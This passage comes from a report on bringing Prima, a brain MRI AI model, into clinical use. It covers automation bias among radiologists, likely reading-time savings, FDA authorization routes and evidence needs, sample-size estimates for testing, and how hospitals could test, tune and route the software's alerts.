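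Automation bias also affects the reading of brain MRI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers examined 20 MRI studies of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, which are weak bulges that can burst. Each reader saw every study once with commercial AI software and once without. The software raised at least one false alarm in half of the studies.

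False alarms strongly affected the three inexperienced readers. Without AI, they confidently dismissed the spots in question 19 times out of 30, but with AI they did so only seven times. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with AI, up from nine without it. The three very experienced readers dismissed the spots 19 times out of 30 both with and without AI.

The software did help the inexperienced readers find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. A hospital might reasonably accept some extra follow-up scans in return. But the experiment did not test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm, and many readers seemed unconcerned about such misses because they assumed the company had tuned its product to miss very little.

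Two of the radiologists gave a different reason for following AI. They said they would feel obliged to follow up a finding they doubted, because of the legal risk if the software turned out to be right. More experience or training wouldn't solve that problem.

Radiologists can also ignore AI when it is right. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five professional societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. It may have happened in LungIMPACT, where 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer had an X-ray that the AI marked as abnormal but a normal radiology report. These patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the AI result and the report were both abnormal.

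The software looked for 29 kinds of abnormality, so in some of the 53 cases it may have flagged something unrelated to the cancer, such as an enlarged heart. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by the people who wrote the reports. It would therefore be wrong to count all 53 as cancers that AI found and people missed.

Those people also had good reason to be skeptical. Experts reviewed 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed, and found that 59% of the AI's flags for opacities (unusually white areas) in that group were false alarms. They recommended some action for 4,994 of the X-rays, or 19%. The abstract gives this number as 6,750, but that seems to include 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

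Checking AI output also takes time. In Singapore, radiologists removed at least one AI suggestion from 47% of the X-rays. They were still faster overall, but that may not hold for a model with dozens of outputs. At the balanced cut-off discussed earlier, a model with Prima's average AUROC would raise about eight false flags on a normal scan. If a radiologist spent 20 seconds dismissing each one, that would add nearly three minutes to a 15-minute reading. The 15.5% that Northwestern's radiologists saved would be about 2.3 minutes of the same reading.

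Several designs might reduce these problems, although the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

- **Radiologists decide first and see the AI output afterwards.** *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment in which participants gave an answer before and after seeing AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, and correct feedback raised it by 13.4. The drop is much smaller than in the mammography experiment, perhaps partly because participants had already committed to an answer, though the tasks also differed. The drawback is that this removes most of the time saving. In three studies in the efficiency review, clinicians used AI after their normal reading, and the task took longer.
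- **Radiologists accept or reject each finding.** The Singapore tool required this. The many rejections suggest that the radiologists were paying attention, although 12 seconds per normal X-ray suggests that they may have paid less attention when there was nothing to reject.
- **The software sends fewer alerts.** Northwestern's system ignored small pneumothoraxes and patients who had recently had chest surgery. It produced about one alert a day from more than 1,000 X-rays, and 72% of the alerts were for a real pneumothorax.
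- **A second person reads the riskiest scans.** MASAI did this for mammograms with high risk scores. It protects against one radiologist's misplaced trust, but it uses more of the staff time that hospitals are short of.

Sending fewer alerts looks like the most practical option for Prima. A hospital could start with alerts for two or three types of emergency and hide Prima's other scores until the radiologist has finished a first reading.

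### What carries over to brain MRI

| Result elsewhere | What it depended on | Would it apply to brain MRI? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster reports through prioritization (Woznitza and colleagues) | A queue of a day or more | Probably, for planned scans |
| Fewer vascular events after stroke (Zhang and colleagues) | Treatment advice along with image analysis | Unclear, and Prima gives no such advice |
| 15.5% less time per report (Huang and colleagues) | A model that drafts text | Plausibly for Neuro-VL, but not for Prima |
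| 44.3% less reading (MASAI) | Two human readers and mostly healthy patients | No |
| Inexperienced readers accept false alarms (Kim and colleagues) | No special conditions | Yes, since the test used brain MRI |

Only small studies have directly measured how AI affects reading times for brain MRI. In the aneurysm experiment, average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136, and even the very experienced readers were about 23% faster. But the readers were looking for one kind of abnormality in one kind of image. A radiologist reading a full brain MRI must also consider everything else that could be wrong, so AI would probably save a smaller share of the reading time.

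*Automated assessment of brain MRIs in multiple sclerosis patients* reports a test closer to ordinary work. A trainee radiologist assessed four successive MRIs from each of 35 patients, with and without an AI tool that looked for new and growing lesions. The tool cut the average reading time of 9.05 minutes by 2.83 minutes. Nearly all of the saving came from follow-up scans, where the tool did the tedious work of comparing lesions with the previous scan. On first scans, it saved only about 16 seconds, which could have been due to chance.

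That result is discouraging for Prima, which can't compare scans. It is more encouraging for Neuro-VL, which can.

Results from other MRI examinations are mixed. Sridharan and colleagues cite a study in which AI cut average reading times for narrowing of the spinal canal from 124–274 seconds to 47–71 seconds. For prostate MRI, they cite one in which work took longer with AI. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* includes one study in which times fell from 170 seconds to 66 and another in which they rose from 4.03 minutes to 4.66. The saving seems to depend on the tool and the task, so a hospital would need to measure it locally.

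Even a good result would have a limited effect on staffing. At 15 minutes each, Michigan's roughly 80 brain MRIs a day take 20 hours of radiologists' time. If AI drafts saved 15.5% of that time, as at Northwestern, the department would gain about three hours a day, less than half of one radiologist's working day. That could be enough to stop a backlog from growing, but Prima would first need to draft reports or save as much time another way.

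## Clinical validation and FDA authorization

Prima appears to have no FDA authorization, and a company would need one before selling it to US hospitals for patient care. The easiest use to get authorized would probably be alerting doctors to one or two emergencies, such as bleeding in the brain. But such an alert would count as triage software, which is not allowed to give doctors a list of diagnoses or highlight parts of the scan, so the company would have to leave out most of what Prima can do.

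### Prima's status in December 2026

A general web search on 6 December 2026 found no company developing Prima as a product, no FDA submission and no clinical trial. The search did not cover the FDA's databases or ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials, so it can't rule out an entry in either.

Even a complete search would miss confidential pending applications, and the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices runs months behind. The 4 September 2026 update had 1,614 entries, and the latest decision was dated 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, because the agency finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. If a company offers a hospital a product based on Prima, the hospital should ask for the authorization number and look it up.

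### Why the exemption for decision support doesn't apply

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation of that exemption. It replaced a 2022 version on 6 January, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

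Exempt software must meet all four criteria in the law. Two FDA officials went through them in a March presentation, Faruq and Deoras's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). In plain words:

1. The software does not process or analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
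3. It gives a health professional recommendations and leaves the decision to them.
4. The professional can check the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Prima fails the first criterion because it analyzes MRI scans. Having a radiologist confirm every result would not change that. Prima's emergency alerts would probably fail the fourth criterion too, since the FDA expects people to rely more on software when they have little time to think. Faruq and Deoras gave the example of software that warns of a stroke using only a patient's records. The FDA regulates it as a device even though it doesn't analyze images.

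Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the FDA's 2026 guidance relaxed the rules for some software, but that Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute expected it to have little effect on traditional radiology AI.

One of the FDA's examples suggests a simpler way to provide part of what Prima does. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that drafts a summary with a recommended diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, as long as the software meets the other conditions. The FDA does intend to enforce those rules if the software also reads the image.

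Prima learned its referral suggestions from a table that matches diagnoses to specialists. A hospital could apply such a table to the diagnosis in a finished radiology report, and might need no FDA authorization for that function. The suggestion would arrive later than Prima's, but the delay may matter little for a planned scan. The hospital would need to base the table on accepted medical sources and should exclude emergencies.

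### Three routes to the market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most radiology software is in class II, for moderate risk, where each type of device has its own "special controls", such as required tests and warnings. Devices have three main routes to authorization.

| Route | What the manufacturer must show | Entries on the FDA's AI list |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market (the predicate) | 1,553 (96.2%) |
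| De Novo | The device is new, has no predicate, and is safe and effective enough for class I or II | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective on its own evidence | 21 (1.3%) |

Given IntuitionLabs' counts, a company would look for a predicate first. Under 510(k), a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. This route usually takes less work, but it limits what the company can claim.

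A company that goes through De Novo has a harder path than those that follow, which can use its device as a predicate. The class for software that both detects and diagnoses findings began with a De Novo request. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground*, the classification applied from May 2018, although the formal rule took effect in June 2025.

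Prima seems unlikely to need premarket approval while a radiologist still reads every scan. A version that declared scans normal without a radiologist would carry much more risk, and the FDA might well require more evidence for it.

### Where Prima's outputs would fit

Four existing classes matter most for software like Prima. All of them are in class II and require a 510(k).

| Type of software | What it may do | Main limit |
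|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification | Tell chosen clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting | May not mark the image or remove scans from the queue |
| Detection | Mark areas that may be abnormal | May not recommend a diagnosis |
| Diagnosis of lesions suspicious for cancer | Characterize a lesion that the doctor has already found | Covers only suspected cancer |
| Combined detection and diagnosis | Find, locate and characterize specific findings | May not replace a doctor's full review |

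Under the definition in the FDA's *Product Classification*, triage software may pass on only the triage result and the notification from its image analysis. The rule, as reproduced by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, also requires the hospital's usual reading of scans to continue alongside the software. According to RAPS's *Chapter 8. Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, from a textbook for regulatory specialists, manufacturers may not claim that triage products detect or diagnose disease.

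The diagnostic class, listed in the government's online rulebook (eCFR) as *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, includes MRI but does not cover strokes, infections or malformations.

No FDA document assigns Prima to a class, and the agency would decide based on the manufacturer's claims, so the following matches are an interpretation.

| Prima output | Likely class | Main difficulty |
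|---|---|---|
| Alert for a suspected emergency | Triage | Each condition needs its own evidence |
| Urgency level for every scan | Triage, or possibly De Novo | A "normal" rating also implies that a scan can wait |
| Scores for 52 diagnoses | Combined detection and diagnosis for some, probably De Novo for the full list | Software in the combined class also locates each finding |
| Heat maps | Detection, or combined detection and diagnosis | Triage software may not show them |
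| Suggested specialist | Triage, if it only decides who gets the alert; otherwise probably De Novo | No existing class clearly covers referral advice based on images |

A company could divide Prima into several products and start with a triage product that issues alerts for two or three types of emergency. But a triage product can't include a heat map, which would help a radiologist dismiss a false alarm quickly. Without one, the radiologist would have to search a study of about 1,600 slices for whatever set off the alert.

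The company would also need a suitable predicate device. Many of the best-known triage products analyze CT scans, so the FDA might ask whether MRI raises new questions, for example about missing sequences or images blurred by movement.

### The failed attempt to end premarket review

In early 2026 there was some chance that the FDA would greatly relax these requirements. The radiology AI company Harrison.ai had asked it to exempt all four types of software from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The petition dates from October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, and the FDA published it for comment on 29 December.

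The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 comments had opposed it. One opponent, the Coalition for Health AI, represents nearly 3,000 organizations. It argued that the current system "successfully filters out under-performing algorithms that could harm patients", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

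Harrison.ai argued, in part, that a manufacturer with one clearance would know how to develop and test its next product and could monitor it after release. The FDA replied that, according to its own records, over several years it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. The reasons always included problems with the performance tests or their results, even though many of the companies already had an authorization for similar software.

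This is a good argument, although a hold means that the FDA wanted more information or better evidence, which doesn't prove that the product was dangerous. But if experienced companies regularly submit inadequate tests, letting them judge their own seems unwise.

The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would easily notice if an update made the software worse. Often nobody knows the true diagnosis until after the software has contributed to a mistake. The experiments on automation bias support the agency's view, since even very experienced radiologists followed many wrong suggestions.

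The petition would probably have done little for Prima at first, because a new company wouldn't have an earlier clearance to build on. It could have helped an established imaging company that licensed the model.

The issue of exemption may well return. In January 2021, at the end of Donald Trump's first term, his administration proposed dropping 510(k) review for a range of products that included AI software. The Biden administration withdrew the plan that April, according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that in 2026 the FDA argued that an exemption would be against the public interest and that the agency had no legal power to grant this one. No exemption for these four types of software appears to have taken effect since.

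### What the FDA has already authorized

Prima would not be the first radiology foundation model to go through FDA review. Aidoc, whose hemorrhage alerts did not change report times in the study by Savage and colleagues, received clearance in 2026 for a triage product built on a foundation model, according to IntuitionLabs. The product fits an existing device class because of the information it gives doctors, regardless of the type of model that produces the alert.

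Other cleared products may contain similar models that their manufacturers haven't disclosed. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (software as a medical device) reports that manufacturers describe new designs with the familiar term "deep learning" to make equivalence easier to show. The FDA has said it will look for ways to label foundation models on its list. Until it labels them, counting them is difficult.

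Darmiyan's brain MRI software, BrainSee, received FDA authorization through the De Novo route. It predicts, as a score from 0 to 100, whether a patient with mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's dementia within five years, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears AI that predicts Alzheimer's progression from an MRI scan*. Its authorization shows that the FDA will authorize a new kind of brain MRI software. But BrainSee's developer had one main question to answer, because the software makes one prediction for one group of patients, while Prima's developers would have to answer 52 such questions, as well as those about urgency and referral.

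DeepHealth's Prostate AI is closer to Prima in what it shows the radiologist. It finds lesions on prostate MRI, classifies their risk and helps with the report, and it has 510(k) clearance, according to Imaging Technology News (2026). According to the same announcement, the software detected 27% more lesions in real-world use. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the extra lesions were harmless. The product covers only one organ and essentially one disease.

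These precedents suggest that Prima's breadth would be a bigger obstacle than its design. A company could reduce the problem by adding diagnoses gradually, starting with those common enough to test properly.

### The evidence Prima would need

The table lists five steps, from easiest to hardest. The third column describes usual practice for class II software, and the FDA can ask for more.

| Step | What it shows | Does the FDA usually require it? | Prima so far |
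|---|---|---|---|
| Locked version | Hospitals will get the same model that the company tested | Yes | Parameters released, but no published cut-off for alerts |
| Test at several outside hospitals | The model works on unfamiliar patients and scanners | Yes, but stored scans are enough | Sensitivity on four public collections, with no false alarm rates |
| Reader study | Doctors do better with the software | Usually for detection and diagnosis, but not for triage | None |
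| Silent prospective test | The system works on new scans as they arrive | Usually not | None, though NeuroVFM had about a week |
| Outcome trial | Patients benefit | Rarely | None |

#### A locked version

Locking means fixing everything that affects the output before the test begins. For Prima, this includes the image preparation, the cut-offs and the choice between the image-only version and the one that also uses the patient's history. The second version relies on an OpenAI model that the company can't lock, which is another reason to start with images alone.

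The company would also have to choose between Prima and Michigan's newer models, because the evidence for one can't simply support another.

#### Outside hospitals

The special controls for triage software require accuracy results with confidence intervals. They also require separate results by factors such as lesion type, disease stage and imaging equipment, according to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*. The manufacturer must show that triage is effective, for example by showing that the chosen clinicians see urgent scans sooner. The Michigan team has not measured the full time from the end of a scan to an alert, so a company would also have to do that.

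It would also need better labels than GPT-4's readings of radiology reports. Companies usually have several radiologists read the test scans independently and use the majority verdict. This is expensive but can reveal diseases the original radiologist missed.

Prima might struggle to win FDA authorization even for hemorrhage. Makers of triage software have commonly tried to show at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Prima's mean AUROC for hemorrhage at Michigan was 87.7%, which corresponds to about 79% sensitivity and 79% specificity if the scores for scans with and without hemorrhage follow bell curves of equal width. Label errors tend to lower measured AUROC, so the real figures could be higher, but a company should check this before paying for a large study.

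#### Reader studies

In a typical reader study, radiologists read the same scans with and without the software, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases, and the company compares their accuracy. For combined detection and diagnosis software, the eCFR requires results broken down by users' experience as well as by patients and equipment. Separating results by experience is sensible because false alarms on brain MRI misled inexperienced readers far more than experts.

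Such a study would take 1,800 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person, if 12 radiologists each read 300 brain MRIs twice at 15 minutes per reading. And 300 scans can't include enough cases of each of the 52 diagnoses.

The FDA's guidance on clinical studies for detection software does not cover the combined class, according to Innolitics. A company with a model as broad as Prima should therefore discuss its study design with the agency in advance through the Q-Submission program, which the FDA recommended when it refused the Harrison.ai petition.

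Reader studies also have limits, because radiologists may use the software differently in a busy hospital. In a study, they know they are in an experiment, they have no phone calls to answer, and the cases usually include far more disease than they would see in a normal day's work.

#### Silent tests and outcome trials

Hospitals and clinicians often want more evidence than the FDA requires. A silent prospective test can reveal practical failures, such as studies that never reach the software or alerts that arrive after the radiologist has read the scan. An outcome trial measures whether patients recover better or at least get treatment sooner. The LungIMPACT trial shows why outcomes need to be measured, since faster X-ray reports did not lead to earlier cancer diagnoses.

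An analysis of 691 cleared AI devices, cited by IntuitionLabs, found data from randomized trials for only six. Clearing a triage tool without such a trial is defensible if a radiologist still reads every scan. Requiring a large trial for each tool would delay useful software and favor the biggest companies. But without one, hospitals can infer little from FDA clearance about whether the software will improve care.

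The best next step for Prima would probably be a silent test at two or three hospitals outside Michigan. It would cost much less than an outcome trial and would provide the false alarm rates that Prima's public tests lack.

### How many scans a test needs

The number of patients with the disease usually determines the size of a test. Suppose a company expects 90% sensitivity for a condition and wants to measure it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula is

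*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the margin of error. This gives 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025 = 138.3, so the test needs 139 patients with the condition. If the company takes every scan as it comes, the total depends on how common the condition is.

| Share of scans with the condition | Scans needed for 139 cases | Time at Michigan's rate of 80 a day |
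|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,390 | 17 days |
| 1% | 13,900 | 6 months |
| 0.5% | 27,800 | 11 months |
| 0.15% | About 93,000 | 3 years |

For a condition present in 0.5% of scans, the company would need nearly as many studies as Michigan's entire test year. The last row shows roughly the frequency of Dandy-Walker malformation. Michigan's test year included about 45 cases of it, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% only to within about nine percentage points.

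These totals are also averages, so a sample of 27,800 scans would contain fewer than 139 cases about half the time. To be 95% sure of getting 139, the company would need about 32,000 scans. To get the same precision for Siemens, Philips and GE scanners separately, it would need about three times as many cases.

Prima's test exceeded the minimum of 22,338 studies that Lyu and colleagues calculated, but this is not evidence that it was large enough for each diagnosis. The minimum comes from a formula for comparing two groups of 11,169 patients. The team treated the earlier model's AUROC of 78% as a share of patients, and entered the same 78% for Prima with a margin of two points. A study designed on the assumption that two models are equally good can't be expected to show that one is better. In effect, the formula gives the sample size needed to show that Prima is no more than two points worse.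 This doesn't invalidate Prima's results.

A company can avoid most of this work by choosing which scans to test. It could measure both sensitivity and specificity to within five percentage points with 278 scans from several hospitals, 139 with the condition and 139 without it. This is legitimate, and it is the main reason that tests for the FDA can be much smaller than Michigan's.

However, a margin of five points is too wide for planning an alert system. If the measured specificity is 90%, the true value could be between 85% and 95%, so a hospital doing 80 scans a day could get between 4 and 12 false alarms a day. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 3,460 scans without the condition. A selected set may also leave out the odd-looking but harmless scans that cause false alarms in practice. A reasonable plan would use a selected set to measure sensitivity for rare emergencies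 and a few months of unselected scans to count false alarms.

### Certifying AI the way hospitals train doctors

Testing 52 diagnoses one at a time is slow, and a model that can discuss any scan has no fixed list of diagnoses to test. Rajpurkar and Topol propose certifying AI in stages to address this problem. Lyu and colleagues claim to have addressed only the first stage, a test of basic competence. If the later stages follow medical training, a model would work under close supervision before it got more independence.

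The proposal has no legal force, but the FDA has begun to consider something similar. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the discussion paper's approach to testing new products. A developer would first run its model on standard test sets (benchmarking), then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example with real patients' data, a silent test or a prospective study.

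The amount of evidence needed would depend on how much the software does without a doctor and how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. A program that offers background information would need less evidence than one that acts by itself.

Lenz, who advises device companies, thought benchmarking and clinical confirmation were mostly new names for tests manufacturers already run. That seems right for a product with a narrow purpose. The change could matter more for a model such as Neuro-VL, which can answer open-ended questions, because a manufacturer can't list and test every possible answer in advance.

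Examinations for AI would need to include more hospitals and more unusual scans than examinations for doctors. A model can do well on a standard test and then fail on images from a scanner that was not in its training data, with no sign that anything is wrong. This is less of a risk with doctors, who can usually work in another hospital after passing an examination in one and will often notice when a case is unfamiliar.

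The paper is also only a set of questions. The FDA invited comments until 19 October 2026 and said that the paper neither proposes nor changes policy. It covers generative AI, so it would matter more for Neuro-VL than for Prima, which only produces scores. A company submitting Prima in December 2026 would have to use the existing routes.

The paper also discusses accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz noted that the FDA has been reluctant to do this in practice. That trade would be risky with Prima unless hospitals could reliably find missed diagnoses, because a missed hemorrhage produces no alert for anyone to review.

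### Updating the model after authorization

AI models improve quickly, but a company that had to file a new 510(k) for every important change might leave an old model in place. To address this, the FDA allows predetermined change control plans, for which Congress gave it explicit authority in 2022. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks the changes could create. If the FDA accepts the plan with the original application, the company can make those changes without filing another 510(k).

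The FDA pointed to these plans as an alternative when it refused the exemption, and it has begun to include them in its device classes. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* creates a class for software that measures things in images and has such a plan. The order took effect on 17 June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools*. Prima doesn't measure anything, so it would not fit this class, but its manufacturer could still propose a plan.

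| Possible change to Prima | Could a change plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Retraining with scans from a new type of scanner | Probably |
| A different cut-off for hemorrhage alerts | Probably, within stated limits |
| A replacement for OpenAI's text model | Perhaps, if the plan includes retraining and a full retest |
| A new diagnosis | Probably not, because it changes what the software is for |
| Replacing Prima with Neuro-VL | Almost certainly not |

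The plan needs fixed passing thresholds. For example, the company could promise to release a retrained model only if its sensitivity for hemorrhage is no more than two percentage points lower on a reserved set of scans. To detect a drop that small, the set would need many hundreds of hemorrhages. The company would also need fresh scans from time to time, because using the same set for every update would gradually tune the model to that set.

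### Who would be responsible, and what the license allows

Prima needs a legal manufacturer, the organization that puts its name on the device and answers to the FDA for it. The manufacturer runs a quality system, investigates complaints, reports serious malfunctions and recalls the product if necessary. The University of Michigan could do this, but universities more often license their inventions to a start-up or an established company. A maker of PACS software might be a good choice, because its software already handles the images and it already has a support team.

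Lyu and colleagues promised to release Prima's parameters under the MIT license but "for investigational use only". These terms seem to conflict, because the standard MIT license allows anyone to copy, change and sell the material. The restriction may only mean that Prima is not an authorized medical device. A company should get written clarification from the university before investing in Prima. A copyright license can't replace FDA authorization, because it only covers what the owner permits.

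In addition to the parameters, a manufacturer would need to know how the team trained the model and on which patients, because the FDA would ask. It would also need suitable scans to retrain the model. Michigan does not release the scans publicly, and Lyu and colleagues limit any sharing to non-commercial academic and investigational purposes. The manufacturer would therefore probably have to partner with the laboratory.

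In its discussion paper, the FDA raises one possible solution, a confidential "master file" for a foundation model. The laboratory could give the technical details directly to the FDA, and several companies could refer to the file in their own applications. This might also suit Neuro-VL, since Zhao and colleagues have made its parameters public.

Hospital researchers can study Prima without waiting for a manufacturer. With the usual ethics and privacy approvals, they can run it on stored scans, or on new ones without showing clinicians the results. Using it to guide care without FDA authorization is harder to justify. The FDA exempts licensed practitioners from registering devices they make only for their own practice, but it would be a stretch to apply this exemption to a health system that runs Prima on every patient.

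If doctors see Prima's output as part of a study, the FDA's rules for investigational devices can apply. A study with significant risk needs the FDA's permission first, while a hospital's review board can approve one with less risk. Some studies of noninvasive diagnostic tests are exempt if doctors confirm each result with an established method. A trial in which a radiologist promptly reads every scan, flagged or not, might qualify. A trial that moves low-scoring scans to the back of the queue would be harder to justify, because a patient whose hemorrhage Prima missed would wait longer than usual.

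## What a hospital must do before and after installation

A large academic system could probably install a product based on Prima with the staff it already has. A small rural hospital would struggle to test and monitor one alone, mainly because it does too few brain MRIs to find out how many emergencies the software misses. It would probably do better to share an installation with a health system or a regional radiology group.

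The examples below assume an FDA-authorized alert for bleeding on brain MRI and two invented sites, an academic system and a rural hospital. The academic system does 80 brain MRIs a day, about as many as Michigan, and the rural hospital does two. At both, 2% of scans show bleeding.

### How many hospitals use and test imaging AI

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports, from a survey of 2,203 hospitals, that 55% of US hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. Of the hospitals that did, 73% got the tools only from sources other than their electronic health record supplier.

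It is less clear how many hospitals now test imaging AI on their own patients' images, because the best figures specific to imaging come from a 2022 survey. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that 26% of surveyed hospitals with FDA-cleared imaging AI had tested every tool this way, and another 18% had tested some. After installation, 23% did no monitoring.

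More recent figures cover predictive AI in general, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 82% of hospitals using such tools in 2024 had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy, and 74% for bias. Healthcare Dive reported 61% and 44% for 2023. Those lower figures probably count only hospitals that evaluated most of their models, because the paper's own 2023 figures on that basis were 63% and 44%.

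Testing has probably become more common in radiology too, but the hospital executives who answer these surveys may not know what their radiology department does.

### Guidance and badges

The American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI at its 2026 annual meeting. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, had published broader guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. Neither document is law, but together they describe fairly well what a careful hospital would do.

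Both recommend a group that oversees AI from purchase to retirement. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in the version put to the vote, calls for at least one imaging physician in the group and for developers to stay out of decisions about their own products. At Michigan, that would presumably exclude Hollon and Gulani, the chair of radiology, from decisions about Prima, because both co-wrote the Prima paper.

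AI governance committees are already common, at least in larger organizations. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* cites a December 2025 survey in which 84% of responding healthcare organizations had one.

Hospitals can also earn recognition for their procedures. The College's ARCH-AI program recognizes sites that attest to following its recommendations. Radiology Business' undated report, *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, counted 22 health systems with 965 facilities. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June 2026, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification.

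These programs assess the organization and not the product. A certified hospital could still have a hemorrhage alert that works badly on its scans.

### Connecting the software

Images have to pass from the PACS to the model, and results back to the worklist. Standard formats exist for this and for any link to the medical record (DICOM for images, HL7 and FHIR for records), but someone still has to write the rules for which studies go to the model.

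These rules are easy to get wrong. A rule that searches for "MRI brain" in the study's name would skip a study called "MR head, stroke protocol". Another rule might send children's scans to a product authorized only for adults. The College therefore recommends keeping a written record of the rules, along with the model's version and intended use.

It also encourages manufacturers to report whether the software has finished a study, is still processing it or has rejected it. This is especially important for alerts, because a scan without one looks the same whether the model found nothing or never received the images. The worklist should show which occurred.

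If an outside company reads the rural hospital's scans at night, that company also has to connect to the software, because its radiologists use their own worklist and would not see an alert in the hospital's PACS.

### Testing on the hospital's own scans

The American College of Radiology recommends that each practice test the software on local scans from different scanners and protocols, including some of poor quality, and decide beforehand what results it will accept. To qualify for ARCH-AI, a site must have a documented process for local experts to do this, according to the College's *Site Attestation Information*.

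Both sites could start by running the model on a year of stored scans and comparing its alerts with the radiology reports. They could then test it silently on new scans for a few weeks to check for connection problems.

Suppose the true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Academic system | Rural hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Brain MRIs in a year | 29,200 | 730 |
| Hemorrhages | 584 | About 15 |
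| Margin of error for sensitivity | ±2.4 points | ±15 points |
| Margin of error for specificity | ±0.3 points | ±2.2 points |

The rural hospital can measure false alarms quite well but learns little about missed hemorrhages, because it would take more than nine years to collect the 139 hemorrhage cases needed for a margin of five points. It could combine its scans with those of similar hospitals nearby. It could also ask the manufacturer to test the product on a sample that resembles its own patients. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, by the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, recommends asking for this before any purchase.

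### Choosing a cut-off

If the authorized product lets the hospital choose a cut-off, the hospital has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each hemorrhage caught. At Prima's AUROC of 87.7% for hemorrhage, and with the same bell-curve assumption as before, the choices would be roughly as follows.

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Academic system, per week | Rural hospital, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
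| 79% | 79% | 9 caught, 2 missed, 115 false alarms | 12 caught, 3 missed, 150 false alarms |
| 90% | 64% | 7 caught, 4 missed, 55 false alarms | 9 caught, 5 missed, 72 false alarms |
| 95% | 50% | 6 caught, 6 missed, 27 false alarms | 7 caught, 7 missed, 36 false alarms |
| 99% | 25% | 3 caught, 8 missed, 5 false alarms | 4 caught, 11 missed, 7 false alarms |

None of these options is very attractive. The academic system might accept 95% specificity, or about four false alarms a day, for alerts that interrupt someone. It could use a lower cut-off for reordering the worklist, where a false alarm does less harm.

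The rural hospital would get only about three false alarms a week even at the lowest cut-off in the table, which seems tolerable. But a teleradiology company that reads scans for 40 such hospitals would get as many as the academic system.

Hospitals can make similar estimates for products already on the market. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-Backed Lung Cancer Research Bill Sent to President* describes an online calculator that predicts how a product will perform based on how common the disease is among a practice's patients.

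### Who gets the alert

The College recommends that only physicians who could do the same work without AI use its output. For a brain MRI, this usually means a radiologist. Triage software may notify other clinicians too, but an emergency physician in a small hospital often can't tell from the images whether an alert is right.

It seems safest for the software to alert the radiologist on duty first. If that radiologist doesn't open the scan within ten minutes, for example, the software could alert a named backup. Whoever confirms the hemorrhage would then phone the treating doctor, as radiologists do now.

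The academic system can fill both roles from its own staff. The rural hospital would need to put the response time in its contract with the teleradiology company. The hospital probably has no neurosurgeon either, so the main benefit of a correct alert would be an earlier transfer.

### Training and outages

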